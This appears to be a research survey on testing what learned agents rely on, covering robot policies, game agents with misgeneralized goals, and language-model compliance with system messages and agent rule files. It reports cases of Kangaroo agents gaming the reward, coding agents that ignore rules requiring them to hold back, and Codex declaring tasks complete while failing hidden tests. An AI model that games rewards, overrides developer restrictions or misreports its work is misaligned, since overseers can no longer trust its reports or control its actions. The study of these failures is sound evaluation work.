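Some researchers tried to prevent memorisation by making the agent wait for a random time at the start. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under that rule, because everything after the start remains predictable. Sticky actions disturb the game throughout, so an agent has to track the state of the game and adjust. But a lower score with sticky actions doesn't prove that an agent memorised its moves, since an agent that uses the screen may be bad at recovering from errors.

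### An input that seemed unnecessary

Recorded data can also make a useful input look worthless. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, tested a small VLA policy with and without the input that reports the state of the robot's own arm. On recorded demonstrations, the two versions were about equally accurate. The error of the version without arm state was between 0.93 and 1.03 times that of the full policy. Their success rates in action, over 500 episodes for each suite, were very different:

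| LIBERO suite | Full policy | Without arm state |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.4% | 33.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 18.2% |
| Goal | 96.8% | 44.0% |
| Long | 85.2% | 2.0% |

The researchers tested whether the version without arm state failed because it had drifted into unrecoverable positions. They saved the exact simulator state just before the grasp in failed Object runs, then let each version continue from there. The full policy succeeded in 94.4% of 36 attempts and the other version in 5.6%, so most of these positions were recoverable with arm state.

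Drift still contributed. When the version without arm state took over from successful runs of the full policy at the same stage, it succeeded in 38.9% of attempts. The researchers think that LIBERO's scenes vary so little that the camera images in the recordings largely reveal the arm's state. They tentatively suggest that giving the policy the arm's state directly helps it learn behaviour that still works away from the demonstrated path.

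### When it helps not to look

Checking inputs less often can improve a policy's performance, despite what these results might suggest. In October 2026, *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) reported that policies for simulated robot arms did much better when they checked their inputs once every 25 steps than when they checked before every step, which almost always led to failure. The researchers generated new demonstrations throughout training, so a lack of data could not explain the difference.

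One possible explanation is that a policy that makes more decisions has more chances to make errors. But policies that chose a new action at every step did well, though not quite as well, when they used observations up to nine steps old. Another possible explanation is that the demonstrator follows a plan that a single observation does not reveal. A policy that chooses a new action at every step may keep switching between plans, while committing to a long sequence of actions keeps it on one. When the simulated demonstrator chose a new plan at every step, the difference shrank but did not disappear, so both explanations may be partly right.

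The driving benchmark by Zhou, Shi and Li contains a similar result. MTR reached 38% of the original goals when it made one plan and followed it without using new observations, but only 15% when it made a new plan every tenth of a second. It reached 51% when it kept using new observations and a controller smoothed its plans.

Park and Levine also found that giving policies a history of observations lowered their error on recorded data but could worsen their performance when they acted, even with unlimited demonstrations. Copying the previous action is one possible reason, but they note that a policy with more inputs also has more ways to encounter something unfamiliar. Letting the policy act, then comparing its actions with what the scripted demonstrator would have done in the same situations, was a better guide to performance. This comparison distinguished policies whose errors on recorded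 data were almost identical.

A robot that follows a long sequence of actions still checks its cameras between sequences, every half second at the simulator's standard 50 steps per second. If a tester moves an object just after a check, the arm will continue towards the old position because its designers chose to let it finish the sequence. The tester can conclude that the robot is ignoring its cameras only if the arm still goes there after the next check.

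## Testing game-playing agents in altered environments

Game-playing agents usually learn what to do from rewards, not written instructions. To find out what an agent is pursuing, a tester therefore has to alter the game instead of swapping the instruction. The tester separates two features that always went together in training and sees which one the agent follows.

During training on the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent could learn to "go right" instead of "get the coin". In a level with the coin elsewhere, those two goals would lead the agent to different places.

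### Wrong goals and lost skills

An agent can fail in an altered game because it no longer knows how to play, and so gets stuck or dies. It can also play as skilfully as before but earn a low reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. A tester learns little about which features an agent uses if it merely gets stuck, since any unfamiliar scene might have confused it.

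A badly chosen reward can also produce similar behaviour. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents scored well without completing the level. The agents did what the reward encouraged, so the designers would need to correct the reward.

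To define goal misgeneralization formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Under one, the agent is seeking some goal *R*. Under the other, it is a "device" *d* that follows a fixed rule without any goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*) and *p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*),

where η is how plausible each goal or rule was before anyone saw the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and the agent explanation is, on average, the more probable one. The researchers checked this on three kinds of path in a small grid world, with a lower number meaning a more probable path:

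| Behaviour after the change | −log *p*, agent | −log *p*, device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Goes to the goal's new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The calculation separates lost skill from goal-seeking, but it rates an agent as equally purposeful whether it heads for the right or the wrong destination. Only the reward distinguishes the two, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify how low the reward must be. The calculation also becomes impractical in larger games, so in the experiments with trained agents the researchers proposed a plausible proxy and checked whether the agent's behaviour fitted it.

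### The coin that the agent could not see

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on newly generated levels, so the agents could not memorise a route. The coin was the only source of reward. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its path. The researchers therefore estimated how often a policy would collect the coin if the coin were invisible to it, which is a blind baseline for a single object. Suppose such a policy would collect the coin in 30 of 100 altered levels. If a trained agent also collected 30 coins, there would be no sign that it used them, but 45 coins would be a sign that it did.

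The trained agents missed the coin less often than this baseline predicted, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level. The coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, but usually too little to change where they went. It is a slight exaggeration to say, as people often do, that these agents ignore the coin.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the altered levels, and more randomisation reduced the misses further. The researchers separately counted how often agents died or got stuck in ordinary levels, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

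### Corners, colours and keys

In another experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Going to the corner still nearly works when the cheese is only a few squares away, which may be why varying its position this way helped less than putting a few coins in entirely different places.

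A second maze separated color from shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Both "something yellow" and "a line" fit the target used in training, so the agent's preference for color is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

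In the third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in the corner of the screen. The proxy, collecting keys, was a step towards the intended goal, and the agent kept pursuing it after it had stopped being useful.

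### Pong and policies that people can read

The researchers arranged the proxy themselves in those experiments, but in Pong a proxy went unnoticed for years. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99, so an agent can position its own paddle well by watching either one.

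Delfosse and colleagues studied agents whose decisions people can inspect. One program lists the objects on the screen and their properties, and fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. This is called a concept bottleneck because the agent can use only these named quantities. A small network learns to choose moves from them, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. They found that the tree for Pong based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

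In one test, the opponent was made invisible while it continued to play. Both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of the networks' inputs had not revealed this dependence on seeing the opponent, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

Hiding an object could hurt an agent's performance just because the screen looks unfamiliar, as black camera images did with robots. Another version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it after it returns the ball. The agent still only has to meet the ball, but *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance drops there too. Delfosse and colleagues also removed the opponent's paddle from the readable agent's inputs. This agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version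 with the invisible opponent, so the ball provided enough information. They suggest that agents relied on the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen.

A readable policy can also let people predict a failure before they test for it. In a grid game called DistShift, the agent has to get round lava to reach a goal, and the lava and goal are always in the same places. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trained a decision tree that solved the game. The tree's rules amounted to following the wall and not stepping into lava, and none of them involved finding the goal. As the researchers expected, the agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. After they retrained it with the goal and lava in random places, its new tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it.

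That tree was the policy itself, whereas a tree copied from a trained network may behave differently from the network. In the same paper's control tasks, such copies earned rewards about 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations lower than the originals. The Pong tree was such a copy, so it gave only a hint of what the networks were doing, which had to be confirmed in the altered games. Training a tree directly avoids the mismatch but can reduce performance. In a simulated lunar landing, the directly trained tree scored −57 and an ordinary network scored 241.

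### Easier versions of familiar games

An agent may do worse in an altered game only because the game is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on changes that should make games easier or leave them about as hard. Its collection, HackAtari, has over 224 variations of more than 33 Atari games, each made by changing values in the game's memory. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the cars stand still. In a variation of Space Invaders, the player's shields move sideways by one or three pixels.

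Every type of agent tested scored lower across about 30 variations of 17 games than in the original games. As a check on whether the variations were simply harder, about 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played both its original version and a variation. People did better on the variation in 13 of the games, usually by a wide margin, and worse in the other two. IMPALA, the ordinary network that handled the variations best, lost more than half its performance in 10 of those 15 games.

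The evidence does not fully support Blüml and colleagues' conclusion that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. They chose the 15 games partly because most agents did badly on the variations, so 10 out of 15 does not estimate how common the problem is. A lower score also does not show what an agent was relying on. People know that a stationary car is harmless, but an agent that has only met moving cars may do badly because a stationary one is unfamiliar. Similarly, an agent that had learned to earn its points in Kangaroo by punching monkeys would score lower in the version without them because it would have lost its source of points.

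Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) show in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* that the way an agent receives its inputs can greatly affect how well it copes with a changed environment. They gave two agents the same type of network and the same list of objects, but one received each object's position on the screen and the other its position relative to the player. When they shifted the whole picture slightly, the agent with screen positions lost 50% of its score and the other about 1%. An agent that learned from pixels lost 88%. The goal and everything needed to reach it had moved together, so these look like failures of skill in which the agents' responses were tied to particular places on the screen.

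On HackAtari variations of ten games, performance fell 30% for the agent given screen positions and 4% for the agent given relative positions. The pixel agent's performance fell only 7%, far less than Blüml and colleagues found for similar agents. The two studies used different sets of variations, which probably explains much of the difference. A single average for robustness therefore means little without a list of the changes tested.

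### Predicting preferences from training history

These experiments mostly test agents after training has ended. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history could predict what it would pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents had the same goal object throughout training, and 96 had one goal and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair.

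Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences among these objects, but they mostly did. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object A over B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A)). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Shape influenced these choices more than colour did, the opposite of the yellow gem result. Both studies used image-processing networks trained in mazes, so neither preference holds for such agents in general. Which feature an agent prefers may depend on the particular shapes and colours.

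Earlier goals also persisted after the agents had learned new ones. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which every feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal is worth some amount *V*. If all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

*w*′ = *w* + ((*V* − *φ*·*w*) / |*φ*|²) *φ*,

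where *w* lists the values of the features and *φ* has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. Suppose *V* is 4 and an agent learns to reach a red cross, then a red diamond:

| Stage | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning the red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After learning the red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The red diamond starts the second stage already worth 2, so "diamond" gains only 1 point before training stops. If the agent had learned the red diamond first, "diamond" would have gained 2. The agent now values the red cross more than the red diamond and would choose it about 73% of the time. A test with only red diamonds would never reveal this. In the trained agents, too, a repeated feature became stronger and limited how much they learned about the new one.

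The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. It uses the same 57 settings for all 298 agents in an enlarged set, which includes some agents trained with a distracting object in the maze. It predicted preferences better than the alternatives the researchers tried, including a version that used only the last goal. It also worked for agents with two goals when fitted only to agents with one. But a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so order had a fairly small effect overall. The agents all had the same kind of network and moved only through mazes, and the researchers trained each one only once.

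### Levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in two percent of training levels was enough to help, but designers cannot assume that the same share will work elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how this share affects what training can achieve in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and *distinguishing* otherwise. If the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to go to the corner, a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, while most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

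Ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose 1% of levels are distinguishing and an agent that follows the proxy loses one point in each. Its average loss is 0.01 points, so training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average may produce this agent. The researchers prove more generally that a policy that fully pursues the proxy can count as good enough when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance of training.

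Their alternative is based on regret, the difference between the best possible result in a level and what the policy achieves:

regret(π, θ) = max *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ),

where *V* is the expected reward for the true goal, θ is the level, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and training tries to make even that regret small. In the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, so the agent's loss would rise from 0.01 points to 1. If training brings the worst regret within some tolerance of its minimum, the policy is within the same tolerance of the best possible average reward for any mixture of the available levels.

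In practice, the adversary has to find those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games. In a maze with cheese usually in the corner, agents given ordinary training followed the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. In a maze with cheese usually on a dish, agents given ordinary training followed the proxy until about 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest regret-based method, which edited levels and used the exact regret, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

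Regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score, can rarely be calculated exactly, and a poor estimate can make training less effective. One method used the highest score recorded so far in a level as the best possible score. In a game with keys and chests, agents seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated regret in those levels. When combined with level editing, it performed worse than ordinary training.

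Designers need a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in those levels, but they do not need to know the proxy or which levels are distinguishing. The reward may be least reliable in rare situations that nobody considered when writing it. When training starts with no distinguishing levels, the adversary can help only if its edits can create some.

### Finding the right alteration when the proxy is unknown

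The same search can help a tester who does not know what a finished agent relies on. By watching the agent play levels with high regret, the tester can see where it does badly and sometimes what it does instead of the intended task. Some of these levels may just be difficult for the agent, so someone still has to check whether it failed through lack of skill.

Testers can also look for coincidences in the training environment, such as objects that never move or pairs that always move together. There may be many, and Dillies and colleagues show that software can make the same error as an agent because of the same coincidence. Their program, which reconstructs a game's rules from recordings of its internal memory, equated the opponent's speed in Pong with the ball's speed because that rule was simpler than the true one and nearly always fitted. They suggest changing the ball's speed directly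 to expose such errors.

Testers can also try many alterations and see which ones matter, and this has recently become much faster. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites Atari games so that agents can train on 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. Testers can edit the rewritten rules to make changes that were impossible through the original game's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. In 15 of these games, agents again mostly performed worse when the researchers altered the game, even when the change made it simpler. The researchers caution that some alterations change the objective or the best strategy, in which case a lower score has no clear meaning.

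Even a well-chosen alteration may not show which proxy an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin might have learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent passed through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so it had learned to move right.

The same agent's critic estimates how much reward lies ahead. During training, the part that chooses actions learns from those estimates, but the two parts had learned different things. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

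## Measuring whether language models follow the instructions they are given

Language models receive their goals in words, whereas testers have to infer a game-playing agent's goals from its behaviour. Testers can therefore give a language model a rule, such as "run the tests before you finish", and count how often it complies. A high compliance rate doesn't prove that the model is following the rule, because it may do what the rule says for other reasons.

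### The rate without the rule

Suppose a company gives that rule to a coding agent, a language-model program that reads and edits software. The agent runs the tests in 90 of 100 sessions with the rule and in 85 of 100 similar sessions without it. The rule has raised the rate by only 5 percentage points, even though 90% looks like good compliance.

Without the rule, the agent would have skipped the tests in about 15 of every 100 sessions. If the rule never put it off running them, the share of those sessions that the rule changed is

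(with − without) / (1 − without) = (0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.33.

Even this is uncertain, because chance alone would often produce a gap of 5 points between two sets of 100 sessions. The company would need about 680 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Testers can avoid most of this problem with a rule that no agent would follow by accident. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told the coding agent Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". The comment appeared in 67.7% of 529 functions with the instruction and in 0 of 524 without it. Compliance was lower than in the tests example, but the instruction changed the agent's behaviour far more.

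Models usually follow some of a real project's rules before being told about them. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) checked the work of three models against project norms that the task descriptions did not mention. The models already met 43% to 52% of them, perhaps by imitating the existing code. If someone added those norms to the instructions and then measured compliance, about half of that compliance could be unrelated to the added instructions.

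### Ruling out inability, conflict and ambiguity

An agent that breaks a rule has not necessarily neglected it. Each of the other common causes needs its own control:

| Cause | Example with "run the tests" | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent cannot get the test program to work | Give the instruction alone, in an easy task |
| Conflict | The user also told the agent to finish within a minute | Remove the competing instruction and keep everything else |
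| Ambiguity | The rule does not say whether one test is enough | Rewrite the rule precisely and see whether behaviour changes |
| Neglect | The rule is clear, feasible and unopposed, but makes no difference | Compare sessions with and without the rule |

Testers also have to check that the instruction reached the model and that it applied to the task. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) turned 823 project rules into automatic checks. Each check first tests whether the agent did any work that the rule covers, and returns "inapplicable" if it did not. Without this step, an agent that never touched a database would get credit for following every rule about databases. *Harness-IF* (2026) likewise scores each rule as pass, fail or not applicable.

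### When the system message and the user disagree

Chat systems usually keep the developer's instructions, called the system message, separate from the user's. When the two conflict, developers generally intend the system message to take priority. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether it does. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory requirements, such as answering only in English or only in French. They put one requirement in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task, then made a second version with the two swapped, which gave 1,200 prompts in total. A program checked which requirement each answer met.

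To rule out inability, the researchers also gave the models each requirement alone. In another version, they added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message. These are the results for the shorter prompts:

| Model | Followed a single requirement | Followed the system message in a conflict | Same, with added emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
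| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

A model that preferred English to French, whoever asked for it, would have followed the system message in half of the language conflicts. Most of the models followed it far less often, so they must have favoured the user's message or met neither requirement. The user's message came last and contained the task, so its position may have mattered as much as its author. The models seldom pointed out the contradiction, with rates ranging from 0.1% of answers for Qwen to 20.3% for Llama 70B.

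These models could have followed the system message. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) amplified the system message's influence inside Llama 8B, which raised the model's rate of following it on the same prompts from 6.8% to 83.5%.

Newer models do better, though not uniformly. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models keep to the intended order of priority, GPT-4o's six scores ranged from 59 to 94 out of 100, while those of GPT-5.4, set to think only briefly, ranged from 89 to 100. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over format, wording and style. Some tended to follow the system message and others the user's, while for the rest it made no clear difference which message held an instruction. The system message had more influence on the larger Gemma 4 models than on the smaller ones. The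 low figures from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models, but developers still have to test the model they use.

### Many instructions at once

Compliance also falls as the number of instructions grows. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports a follow rate of about 96% with a single instruction. With twenty instructions, the rate was 60% for a Claude Sonnet model, 43% for a Gemini model and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

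*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored 5,993 reports that models had written after being told to include between 10 and 500 keywords. With 10 keywords, each of the 24 model configurations included 92% to 100% of them. With 500, the share ranged from 7% to 69%. The best configuration still included about 345 of the 500 keywords, so it followed many more instructions than it did when given 10, though a smaller share of them.

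Some studies count only answers that break no rules, which makes the decline look steeper. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), an overview of this research, five models tested with 10 to 160 rules produced almost no perfect answers once there were 80. But a model can score near zero while following nearly every rule. If it follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7% of its answers will be perfect.

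Adding instructions can also create conflicts. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that instructions that are hard to satisfy together, such as limits on words, sentences and words per sentence, explain part of the decline. Suppose an answer must have at least ten sentences, at most 50 words, and at least eight words in each sentence. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but all three cannot, since ten such sentences need at least 80 words. A tester who checked the rules only in pairs would miss the conflict and might blame the model.

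Conflicting instructions and inability do not explain every failure to follow instructions. *Instruction Capacity* also reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brought joint compliance back to 90–100%. Repetition doesn't make a task easier or remove a contradiction, so in those cases the models could probably have complied without it.

### Rule files in real projects

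Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of a session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared such files with the changes agents made to 268 projects. They used a language model to write a small checking program for each instruction and could test 2,053 instructions on real changes. On average, agents complied in 59.8% of the changes to which an instruction applied. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

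This split is hard to interpret because the researchers had no comparable changes made without the file. An agent with fixed habits that never read the file would also "follow" some instructions every time and others never. Half the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, although most of those that applied to at least five were still followed either always or never. The researchers also examined 94 of the checks and found that only 67 tested the right thing. The most common error was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, which would make agents look less compliant than they were.

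Sometimes an instruction conflicts with a project's existing code. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, studied 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. Existing code already broke 33 of them when they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. An agent in such a project reads a rule in its instruction file that is broken by the code it is supposed to extend.

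In later changes, however, new violations of these rules were rare, appearing in 0.29% of changes made with an agent's help and 0.16% of other changes, a difference based on only 14 violations. This is consistent with Voria and colleagues' much lower compliance figures. Most changes would never introduce a forbidden dependency anyway, so almost any agent would score close to 100% on such a rule, even without reading it.

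Results are very different for rules that require an agent to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents in projects that restrict contributions made with AI. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but none declined to contribute or left a step to a human when the rules required it. The agents may have noticed these rules and still not followed them, because the rules conflict with the user's request to do the work. The samples were also small, and 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true compliance rate as high as 11.6%.

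### Following the file without solving more tasks

An agent can follow a rule file closely without solving more tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave four coding agents the same programming tasks with and without these files. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that gap could come from differences between projects, since projects whose files mention uv are probably built around it. But agents also used project-specific tools more when the same tasks came with a file.

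The success rate hardly changed. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance, and files written by language models lowered it slightly. The agents also ran more tests and read more of the code, and the model-written files increased costs by 20% or more. A file that specifies which tool to use can change how an agent works without helping it find the bug.

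In July, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reported a similar result. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without the file and 55.6% with it, while OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Khatri also examined attempts that nearly succeeded, which suggest why the rates barely changed. In one, the agent was asked to renew a login before it expired but wrote code that tried again after a failure. It needed better judgement, which no fact in the file would have supplied. However, with only 17 tasks, the experiment had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so it cannot rule out a useful gain.

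One of Khatri's files warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it. The drop comes from a handful of tasks and could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the agent used the warning. A tester who looked only at the share of tasks solved would have missed it.

McMillan's 67.7% is compatible with Gloaguen and colleagues' conclusion that agents follow these files well, because the two studies set different standards. Gloaguen and colleagues counted how often agents used a tool, while McMillan checked every place where the rule applied. An agent that uses uv in every session can still leave the required comment out of a third of its functions.

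### Compliance over a long session

By checking every function, McMillan could also see when the agent stopped complying. The odds that a function had the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. If compliance started at 70%, it would be about 57% ten functions later. Compliance fell steeply when the agent built a dashboard but showed no steady decline when it added a login system. In the dashboard's component files, the comment appeared in 98% of the first three functions, 66% of the fourth to fifteenth, and 14% of the sixteenth to twenty-third.

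This is unusually good evidence of neglect. The agent had shown that it could add the comment, the instruction was unambiguous, and the comment never appeared without the instruction. Half the sessions took 14 turns or fewer, so the scaffold had probably not lost the rule by summarising the conversation, which is how the agent that deleted emails lost its rule. However, McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so other researchers still need to test it in an experiment designed for that purpose.

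Other features of the file mattered much less. Compliance was between 60.0% and 67.7% whether the file had 25 lines or 500, and moving the instruction within the file made no detectable difference. McMillan added text around a single rule and scored only that rule, whereas the studies of many instructions scored every rule they added. A longer file may therefore barely reduce compliance with one simple rule, even if the agent cannot follow every instruction in the file.

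More surprisingly, a second file that forbade such comments had no effect. Compliance was 63.7% without it and 64.1% with it. The main file said that an audit system needed the comment, which may have made that instruction more likely to be followed.

### Four agents and one ambiguous file

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a series of small tasks with no file, a 278-word rule file, or a neutral file of similar length. The neutral file is a null edit, which separates the effect of the rules from the effect of simply having more to read. Hidden tests, written in advance from the task descriptions, scored the agents' final programs:

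| Agent | No file | Rule file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex's score fell because it followed one of the rules more strictly than the other agents did. The file required a unique key for any operation a user might repeat, such as a payment, so that the operation would not take effect twice. It also instructed agents to do exactly what the task asked. Codex demanded the key where the task had not mentioned one, and the hidden tests never supplied it. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete even though it failed more than half of the hidden tests.

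Dhuri had not intended the two rules to clash, and says Codex's reading is defensible. The file even told agents to choose the strictest reading of an unclear requirement. Codex had given one instruction too much weight, but a tester who used the hidden tests to measure obedience would conclude that it had ignored its instructions.

The experiment could not show whether the file prevented the errors it warned about, such as imprecise arithmetic with money, because the agents made none of the errors that Dhuri's automatic checks covered, with or without the file. For the same reason, the experiment could not confirm that compliance fades. The checks flagged somewhat more code by the third step than in the first, but the increase could be chance, and every flag on the finished programs was a false alarm.

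### Rules enforced from outside

Developers can also enforce a rule with separate software, which works even if the model ignores the rule. Dhuri placed a filter between the agents and a simulated online service to block forbidden requests. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 steps (3 without the rule file and 2 with it), and the filter blocked them all. These numbers are too small to show whether the file discouraged attempts. The filter worked only because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance.

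*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) compared written rules with automatic checks on 300 programming tasks. In all three conditions, the agent received a rule file based on the project's documentation and settings. One condition added nothing else, another added criticism from a second language model, and the third added automatic checks that blocked forbidden commands and reported violations. The agent had up to five rounds to correct its work.

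| Condition | Work with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Criticism from another model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The comparison favours the automatic checks because Sharma also used them to score the results, so the agent had already seen and corrected many of the violations that would have counted against it. The checks also make mistakes. People who reviewed 384 violations the checks had found in existing code agreed with about 83% of them.

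The 50.3% is also doubtful because Sharma reports the same result, 151 of 300 with an average of 1.01 violations, for the critic's own verdict on this work. One of the two entries may be an error, or the 50.3% may use a different standard from the other two figures. Sharma did not test the agent without the rule file, so we can't tell how much of the 67.0% came from the written rules.

The gain in tasks solved is more convincing because it was measured with the projects' own tests. It suggests that enforcing the rules did not hinder the work overall, although in one project the number of tasks solved fell from three of six to none. Some rules, such as a ban on one component using another's stored data, are hard to turn into reliable checks. For these, Sharma's system asks a language model to judge compliance and issues only a warning, which the agent can again disregard.

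## Measuring whether language-model agents use the evidence they find

A coding agent receives its rule file at the start of a session, but it has to find much of the other information it needs by listing files, running programs or searching the web. It may find something important and not use it. To detect this, researchers plant useful evidence or alter the evidence an agent will find, then check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

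### Leaving the solution in plain view

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete, working solutions in the environments of three benchmarks, a method they call solution injection. In Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench, where agents repair real software, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated emails and payments, it was a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

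The researchers counted a discovery when the file's name or the command appeared in output the agent received, and an interaction when the agent issued a command that referred to either, such as one to open the file.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b saw it | gpt-oss-120b used it | GLM-4.7 saw it | GLM-4.7 used it | Tasks gpt-oss-120b solved, without and with a planted solution |
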